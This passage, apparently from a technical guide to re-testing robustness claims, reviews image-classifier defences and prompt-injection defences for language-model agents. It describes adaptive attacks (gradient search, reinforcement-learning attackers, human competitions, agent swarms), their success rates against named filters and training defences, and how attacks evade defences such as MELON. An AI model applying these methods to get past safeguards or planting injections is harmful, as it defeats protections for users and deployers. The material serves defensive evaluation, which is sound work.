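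These results don't overturn TRADES in general. The original CIFAR-10 model's score fell only from 56.43% to 53.08% when Croce and Hein re-evaluated it. Most of Li and colleagues' experiments kept the learning rate (the size of each training update) constant. When they lowered it during training, as is common, all three runs at $\beta=1$ were still unstable, but all three at $\beta=3$ were stable. All their experiments used the same fairly small type of network.

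Developers often make the problem worse by saving the version of the model with the highest PGD accuracy during training, which favours a version that has begun to mask its gradients. Li and colleagues instead use the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise. If the estimate is too high, they reject the saved version and add random noise to the first ten batches of the next round of training. On seeds that had produced unstable models, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, while PGD accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%. A developer who checked only PGD accuracy would have concluded that the repair had made the model less robust.

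## Language-model defences tested by attackers who adapt

Language-model researchers have no dependable minimum test like the one AutoAttack gives image researchers, because text is much harder to search. Nasr and colleagues note that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known gradient attack on text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). Many developers therefore test their defences on a static attack set, or run a generic attack with a small budget.

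### Why a static attack set flatters a defence

Developers often train models and filters on known attacks, and the public collections of attacks are small, so a defence may be tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence blocks familiar wording. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

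A static attack also stays the same after a defence blocks it. If a filter blocks a message that sounds like an order, a real attacker can reword it as a routine office procedure and try again.

Old attacks may be a poor test of a model they weren't developed against. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed the attacks from 62 successful runs against three leading models. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had first succeeded against, but in only 12% of trials on the other two.

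A static test sometimes cannot show whether a defence helps. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, so even a useless defence could have had a 0% attack success rate on that test. An adaptive search against the same undefended model succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model.

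### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. They attacked twelve defences from four families. The attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

| Family | Defence | How it is meant to work | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
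| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds wording optimised to block jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Near zero | 100% |
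| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Same | 28% | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Near zero | Over 80% |
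| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the four filters and MELON are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any defence, the static attack succeeded against that model in 30% of scenarios and the adaptive attack succeeded in all of them. The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings and office chat. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, which avoids most problems with judges. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

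Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search, which all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones.

Their gradient attack was GCG, which they used only on RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time. Their reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write attacks. In each session the model made five attempts and saw the response and score after each one. Over many sessions, training favoured whatever scored well. Their third attack kept a pool of candidate texts, had a language model rewrite some of them, and had another model score the results from 1 to 10. It used up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth kind of search was a competition between people.

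MELON worked better when the attacker didn't know how it worked. It runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes that action to the outside text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON's design. Once the attacker had its description and code, the search soon found text that made the agent act differently when it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

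PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the share of user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay even modestly robust if its developers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues also warn that the figures don't rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. Even the defences tested on AgentDojo can't be ranked safely, because the gap between 90% and 94% is only about three scenarios out of 80 and the order changes with the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, for example, the attack success rate was 47% for Spotlighting, 49% for PIGuard and 81% for Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not run one. Their results show that the near-zero rates measured with weaker attacks badly understated what a capable attacker could do.

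### People against automated search

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reasoning and actions and revise their text. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack had tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The pooled human result shows that each of the 29 scenarios has a working attack, so none of them is secure. It does not show that a typical person is better than the search, because it compares the combined efforts of many people with one automated run. A large group will probably succeed at least once even if each member's chance is small, just as one attacker probably will after many attempts.

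Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues add that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, and that the search would probably have done better with several independent runs.

The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence in such a competition. The scoring rewarded short attacks, so competitors had a reason to keep resubmitting trimmed versions of ones that already worked. This could explain why 29% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it, even if Spotlighting didn't make the model weaker.

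*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and found weaknesses in every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Automated attackers have since outperformed people on some of these tests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios from that competition to test a model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI had trained to carry out attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human competitors.

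Kurakin, Karande and colleagues argue in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that human testing may be close to its limit. Less than 1% of attacks from the competition's platform succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks were transferred to the newer models, so the figure has the same weakness as any static test, and people writing new attacks might succeed more often.

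Kurakin's group, at Google DeepMind, then attacked with 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 queries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of seven models, resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios. Three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each resisted in only one scenario. These rates don't apply directly to finished products, because the researchers had switched off Gemini's external defences. The attacker's goals were also random, mostly harmless actions, so a model's caution about harmful actions helped it little.

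### How much adapting to the defence adds

A high attack success rate (ASR) does not by itself show that adapting to the defence helped, since a strong generic attack might have done just as well. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defences on agents that used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to both the model and the defence.

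The adaptive attacks used versions of GCG suited to each kind of defence. Against a detector, the attack searched for text that would both control the agent and pass as safe. Against a filter that blocks gibberish, a related method produced readable text. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 50% against every defence tested. On Vicuna-7B, training on earlier attacks had cut the ASR from 56% to 12%, but the adaptive attack raised it above the original 56%. Without any defence, Llama3-8B had an ASR of only 9%.

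Zhan and colleagues also tested two defences against GCG text optimised without regard to the defence. On Llama3-8B, this text succeeded in 8% of cases against a defence that paraphrases outside content, while text adapted to the defence succeeded in 54%. Against the gibberish filter, the rates were 22% and 61%. Most of the attacks' success therefore came from adapting them to the defence.

The study covers older models and tests one defence at a time, so a combination might hold up better. Real attackers also rarely have full access to a commercial model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. On a small Qwen model, a search that needed only the model's outputs beat GCG, which needs more access, by 45.2% to 24.1%. Surviving GCG alone is therefore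 weak evidence of robustness.

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has 21 scenarios, such as guarding a password or deciding whether to accept a scientific paper. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker saw all the defender's earlier responses, but the defender had no memory of previous rounds.

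| Defending model | ASR after 1 round | ASR after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3–19.0%, in the abstract on the conference website. The attack success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so neither range is an upper limit.

An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more often than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing from its failures, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. With 15 attempts each, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that history won none.

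Each round is a new session, so these results don't describe one long conversation. In another control, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the ASR from 57% to 31%. A product that keeps its conversation history may therefore be harder to attack, unless the attacker can open a new session.

Results also varied widely between scenarios, which the overall rates don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the password in 30, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in three. On the scientific paper, Gemini accepted false authority 26 times and Opus never did. Adding a paragraph that told the model to trust the original task over later additions cut successful attacks in the paper scenario from 13 of 45 to none. It made no difference in the password scenario, so testing the defence on only one of the two would have been misleading.

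### Defences trained against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails for language models, as it did for image classifiers. Wallace and colleagues instead use large-scale adversarial training, generating new attacks throughout. They reward an attacking model, GPT-Red, for successful injections, and they reward a varied group of defending models for resisting them while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new methods.

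OpenAI used the attacker GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model yet against prompt injection, though they say robustness is still "far from solved". They also use GPT-Red to measure progress. A model trained against one attacker may do unusually well against that attacker, so tests by an unrelated one are better evidence of robustness.

Two of Meta-SecAlign's creators, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, took part in another response. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, point out that earlier training methods score a whole answer at once. This gives a confusing signal when the model does both the user's task and the attacker's. SecOPD instead scores each token by how likely the original model would have been to write it if the injection had been absent. Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B:

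| Defence | Static attacks | Basic adaptive attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The basic attack adapts only to the model's message format, and against Meta-SecAlign it did worse than the static set. Readers can therefore infer little about an attack's strength from the word "adaptive" in a paper. The trained attacker, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning and trains separately against each defence.

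The 9.0% is much better evidence than a static result, because the same method broke Meta-SecAlign. But *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, reports that in most of its tests PISmith's attacker never succeeded and so had no reward to learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only to static attacks. PISmith did sometimes succeed against SecOPD, but a different kind of search might succeed more often.

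SecOPD's result for agents is weaker evidence because its attack success rate of 4.7% on AgentDojo comes from a static attack, the kind of test that made Meta-SecAlign look secure. Peng and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection, and expect that future attacks may break their model.

### Raising the attacker's cost

A breakable defence can still be useful if it stops casual attackers or makes new attacks too expensive for most others. Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that security can depend on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they consider a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors far too low a barrier.

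Their results give some idea of how much harder these defences make an attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. These medians understate the increase because they leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, but 46 queries is still a small obstacle.

Results from newer models strengthen the argument. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, and in 66 when it had 320. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, none succeeded within 150 queries. An attacker therefore needed a very capable model and often hundreds of attempts.

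That protection can shrink even if the defence doesn't change. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks from Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70% of scenarios, but resisted attacks from Gemini 4 Argon in only 31%. Attackers will get better models over time, so a measure of attack effort needs a date as well as a query limit.

The effort needed for a successful attack also varies between targets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others.

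An attacker who can run the same agent privately can fail hundreds of times without alerting the deployer. If every attempt has to go through the live system, monitoring and usage limits may stop the attacker before one succeeds.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Some defences are designed to limit what an attacker can do after fooling the model. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the system turns the user's request into a plan before outside text can influence it. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this information before every action.

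Suppose a user asks who is attending a meeting, and the calendar entry contains an attacker's hidden instruction to send an email. The plan has no step for sending email, and the hidden text cannot add one, however it is worded.

CaMeL's guarantee therefore applies to actions. Outside text cannot change the planned sequence of steps, and the software blocks any action that breaks its rules. The guarantee holds only if the labels, rules and software are correct. For example, if a user pastes in an attacker's text, the system may label it as trusted.

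The guarantee does not ensure that what the agent writes is true, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly leave this problem out of scope. They also demonstrated two ways private information can leak indirectly, one of them through errors that an attacker can trigger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, the language CaMeL uses for its plans. Python's handling of errors and data types makes it hard to prove where information can flow.

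Restricting the agent also makes it somewhat less useful. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded. Such designs have most difficulty when outside text has to determine the action, such as adding an event to a calendar if an email turns out to be an invitation. The system can ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker may mislead the user, and people tire of frequent requests.

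Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so their results are not evidence against it. The researchers suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step does depend on outside text.

A simpler restriction is to check the model's output with ordinary code before the user sees it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets, while output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that output filtering stops this attacker, but unlike CaMeL's guarantee about actions, it doesn't prove that the defence would stop others.

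Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% on an agent using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A language model writes and updates Progent's permissions, so the researchers designed an attack to make that model approve a harmful action. Under this attack, the success rate fell to 2.6%, possibly because the attack required gentler wording, which was also less likely to persuade the agent.

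Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack, from 45% to 27%. The test used one handwritten attack and a weak model, and included no attack that uses only actions the permissions already allow.

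## Re-testing a defence before relying on it

Independent re-tests are much rarer than new defences. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that set out to re-evaluate earlier ones. A deployer who finds no re-test of a defence, or finds two that disagree, may have to run one. The cheapest steps come first, because any of them may settle the matter:

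1. Read the paper's tables for results that no working attack could produce.
2. Obtain the exact code and weights.
3. Reproduce the accuracy on unaltered inputs, then the accuracy under the original attack.
4. Run cheap diagnostics on the attack.
5. Adapt the attack to the defence.
6. Stop when the defence has clearly failed, or when a limit chosen in advance is reached.

Only the first step needs nothing but the paper.

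### Results that no working attack could produce

Carlini and colleagues' guide contains a checklist of flaws that had already spoiled several evaluations. Many of its diagnostics compare two numbers when the evaluator already knows which should be larger. For example, an attack allowed 100 steps could stop after one, so it should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack.

| Comparison | Expected result | What a failure suggests | Are the paper's tables enough? |
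|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps against one step | Many steps do more damage | A bad step size, or a gradient that misleads the attack | Yes, if they list both |
| Larger budget against smaller | Success rises with the budget | The attack is not using its extra freedom | Yes, if they list several budgets |
| No budget at all | Success on practically every input | The attack has a fault, because success is always possible | Rarely |
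| Gradient attack against gradient-free attack | The gradient attack does better | Gradient masking | For averages, but not for single images |
| Gradient attack against random noise | The gradient attack does better | The attack misses easy failures | Sometimes |
| Twice as many steps | Almost no change | The attack stopped too early | Rarely |

Suppose a paper reports these robust accuracies for a classifier that labels 88% of unaltered images correctly:

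| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 72% | 58% | 41% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 65% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| Square Attack, gradient-free | 76% | 67% | 50% | – |

Two entries show that PGD failed, although accuracy falls along every row and the gradient-free attack lowers it least at every budget, as expected. At 8/255, PGD with 100 steps left 63% accuracy, while a single step left 58%. With no limit on the perturbation, PGD left 31%, even though the attacker could have replaced every image with one from another class.

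The first of these entries shows that robust accuracy at 8/255 can be no higher than 58%, so the reader can correct the paper immediately. The second shows that the search failed on 31% of images for which a successful attack certainly existed. That isn't enough to calculate the true robust accuracy at 8/255, but an image that survived this search may well not be robust. If the two entries had been 55% and 0%, the table would have passed every comparison, but PGD could still have been too weak.

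SABRE, a defence that filters an image before classifying it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024) noticed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the SABRE paper reported about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square, so no classifier could do better than guess. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. In another test, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy less than one step of FGSM.

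The paper also reported only 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3. The correct figure is over 90%, so the error made SABRE's advantage look much larger. A reader can catch such an error by looking up the older defence's score elsewhere. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the relevant passage, and it identified both the impossible accuracy and the improvement under attack.

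### The exact code and weights

A short conference paper can't specify every detail of a defence, so Carlini and colleagues treat the source code as the definitive description. They also ask researchers to release the trained model that produced the published results. Retraining is a poor substitute because changing only the random seed can halve a model's robustness, as the unstable TRADES runs showed.

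The tester should record which version of the code they attack, because developers may change it. Carlini reduced the first version of SABRE to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by changing one line. The evaluation code had replaced the filter's useful gradient with an unnecessary rough approximation. SABRE's developers released three more versions, and he broke the CIFAR-10 defence each time with a similarly small change. Two of those versions rounded the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. According to Carlini, the developers first said they had left this rounding out of the released code by mistake. They later removed it and said the new code matched the original experiments.

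Athalye and colleagues point out that if the developers change the defence after a test, the tester needs a new attack that accounts for the change. Rerunning the old attack shows only whether the change stopped that attack.

### Reproducing the original numbers

A re-test starts by measuring accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a mismatch with the published figure usually means the wrong weights or an error in preparing the images. The next step is to rerun the paper's attack with the same settings. On 1,000 images, chance alone can account for a difference of about three percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. A much larger difference needs an explanation before the re-test continues, because breaking a different model is weak evidence about the published one.

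The fourth version of SABRE failed at this stage. The paper reported 93% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but the released code gave 100%. On handwritten digits, the model now classified only 10% of unaltered images correctly. Carlini concluded that this code could not have produced the published results. PGD was making the model more accurate, so he reversed the direction of its steps, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 4%.

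### Diagnostics that need the code

Attack software can also be faulty. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image it had tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. To address such problems, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) introduced AttackBench in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. It ranks implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions, so a tester can start from a reliable one.

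Pintor and colleagues turned six common failures into automatic checks, each with a repair:

| Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | Use BPDA or a numerically stable loss |
| Tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more | Average the gradient over random changes, as in EOT |
| The attack found a successful image and then discarded it | Keep the best image found |
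| The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| The images fool a simplified copy of the model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss that the attack follows |

The first two checks need only ten images and come before the main attack, because running that attack would be a waste if either check failed. On seven defences, robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% before the repairs and 9% or less after them. On an adversarially trained model, none of the checks found a problem, and accuracy stayed at 48%.

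The check without a perturbation budget is the hardest to pass. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of Auto-PGD on six newer defences, and on each defence both versions failed on at least two of the ten images checked. They call these evaluations unreliable. The failures are a good reason to look for a better attack, but they don't show how far accuracy would fall under one.

A diagnostic can also fail because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tested classifiers on voting data, Auto-PGD was sometimes less successful with a larger budget. The researchers found that the models were so confident that rounding erased useful gradients, and they solved the problem by modifying the loss.

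### Planting a failure for the attack to find

All these checks look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead give the attack a problem with a known solution. For each test image, they sample some altered versions well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit. They replace only the last layer of the defended network, with one trained to put the two groups in different classes. Every version at the limit is then an adversarial example for the modified model, and the tester runs the original attack to see if it finds one.

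A random search with about the same number of tries shows how hard the problem is. If random search also succeeds, passing the test means little.

The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two. A failure shows that the attack was too weak to support the claim of robustness, but the defence might still be robust. Defences that detect and reject altered images need a second version of the test, in which the attack must set off the detector. Without it, an attack that ignores the detector could pass.

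### Randomised defences

A defence that makes random choices can pass or fail these comparisons by luck. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choice, so that the defence treats a given input the same way every time. If the attack still fails, the attack has a fault unrelated to randomness. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and average each attack step over several random draws. The attack's success rate should begin to fall as the randomness returns.

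The number of random choices available to a randomised defence is a poor guide to how much protection it gives, because an image that fools the model under a moderate number of them will often fool it under the rest. Comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones is also less informative for these defences. Randomness disrupts both kinds of attack, so similar scores may mean that both failed.

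### Adapting the attack

After fixing a standard attack, the tester tries to work out why the defence might stop it, and then designs an attack that avoids the obstacle. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four stages that follow what a human expert would do. The tester gets the complete defence to classify an image, makes it possible to calculate a useful gradient, takes one FGSM step to confirm that the gradient helps the attack, and then extends the attack to many steps.

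Attacks on similar defences can save a tester much of this work. SABRE's paper compared it with ME-Net, an earlier defence that also preprocessed the image. Researchers had broken ME-Net two months after its publication, but SABRE's developers did not try that attack on their own system. A tester can also craft images against the undefended model and see if they fool the defended one, which avoids using the defence's gradient. If an attack still fails after the tester removes the parts meant to provide security, some other part of the system is blocking it.

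A new attack may be faulty too, so Carlini and colleagues advise trying it first on a defence already known to be broken. They found no attack that was strongest against every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences and likewise found that no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

### Deciding when to stop

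A re-test can end as soon as a valid attack succeeds too often for the deployer's purpose, even if a stronger attack might do more damage. If the defence holds, the decision is harder, and the tester should settle the rule before seeing any results. A sensible rule for images is to continue until all of the following are true:

- Doubling the number of steps no longer helps, and neither do new random starting points.
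- The attack finds planted failures.
- The adapted attack does better than the standard ones.
- A very different kind of attack fools the model on almost no further images.

How long an attack takes to converge depends on its type. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

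They also warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all. Passing therefore shows that the tester has ruled out some attack faults that were common in February 2019, but it proves nothing about the defence.

### Re-testing a language-model defence

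For language models, the number of attempts replaces the number of steps. Extending a run with more attempts can't lower the attack success rate if one success is enough to count a goal as achieved. An attack designed for the defence should also succeed more often than a static attack set. Neither the basic adaptive attack on Meta-SecAlign nor the handwritten one on Progent did, so their low success rates are weak evidence that those defences are secure. The undefended model can serve as the planted failure, because an attack that can't break it is unlikely to reveal much about the defence.

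A re-test should cover both adaptive attackers who know how the defence works and those who learn from repeated queries. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". *RATION* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents may access, includes one fixed attack written with knowledge of the defence and two that learn from feedback. The learning attacks may run the agent up to 200 times per task and stop early if they succeed.

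*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) develops attacks separately for each defence, with a limit of ten rounds. If the defence raises alarms, an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. Ten rounds can reveal a weak defence, but they are too few to support a claim about attackers who keep trying for longer.

Most defences that look secure get different results when the attack adapts to feedback. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. Five of them almost completely stopped a static attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded against four of those five. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's actions, so its result adds to the evidence for that approach.

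Using several attackers also helps. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single model found. But the pool included three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

Nasr and colleagues argue for including human testers. Simple algorithms beat people at attacking image classifiers, but in most of computer security, new attacks still depend on human ingenuity. GPT-Red has since outperformed people on some prompt-injection tests, so a small team may reasonably begin with automated attacks and save its human testers for the defences that survive. Even if an attack fails on every one of 100 randomly chosen goals, its true success rate on goals of that kind could still be about 3%.

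A re-test also needs harmless requests, because a defence that refuses everything would get a perfect score on attacks alone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations leave out false alarms. Its example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, this defence would block 95 attacks and 3,960 legitimate requests, so only about one in 43 blocked requests would be an attack.

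The harmless requests should include some that resemble attacks, such as an email in which a colleague really does ask for a file. Narisetty and colleagues recommend comparing the share of tasks the defended agent completes with the share an undefended agent completes. They also recommend recording the extra computation and how often the system asks the user for approval, since a defence that constantly asks shifts the work to the user.

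### What a re-test costs

Getting a defence to run may take longer than attacking it. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 re-evaluation of ICLR defences, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as testing them. Published code may not run either. For AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents break published image defences, the researchers selected 211 papers with code but could get only 46 to work, after a few hours of effort on each. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, and the researchers stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong.

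The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those papers and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The first two rows below come from the first version of the paper, and the others from the final version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
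|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The exercises use the same kinds of defence, rewritten to be easy to analyse, so a large part of the gap comes from working with messy research code. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to classify an image, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. In the first version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library. Performance on the exercises was also a poor guide to performance on real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many real defences.

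These scores, published in 2025, probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing ones, although they did much worse without earlier methods to build on. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 view that adaptive attacks can't be automated is no longer true in general.

It therefore makes sense to try an agent first, especially since each defence in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 to attack. If the agent produces images that stay within the budget and fool the complete defence, the tester can check them directly. If it fails, the defence may be robust, or the agent may have struggled with the code.

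Agents can also rebuild attacks from papers. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had one model plan each implementation, a second write it and a third check it against the plan. The system reproduced 30 jailbreak attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The average attack success rate was only 0.26 percentage points above the published one, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap was 5.7 points. Giving a second round of repairs only to attacks that had fallen well short also pushed the average up.

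A reproduced attack that does five points worse than the original is therefore no evidence that a defence has improved. Reproductions work much better with the original code. On five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. Having the code raised the success rate of one complicated attack by 48.6 points. A tester who rebuilds an attack from its description alone may conclude that a defence works when the attack only failed because it was rebuilt incorrectly.

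The 30 attacks also show why a re-test needs a variety of attacks. Against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, they succeeded about 9% of the time on average and half never worked, but one that hid the request behind several steps of reconstruction succeeded 82% of the time.

Jailbreak Foundry does not yet rebuild defences, so the tester or a general coding agent still has to do that. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or its code could contain hidden instructions aimed at the agent reading it. Anyone who automates a re-test should run the agent in an isolated environment, without access to passwords or private data.

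## Weighing results that still conflict

Two results may still disagree after a reader has compared the threat models and measurements and, where possible, re-tested the defence. The reader then has to decide how much to rely on it:

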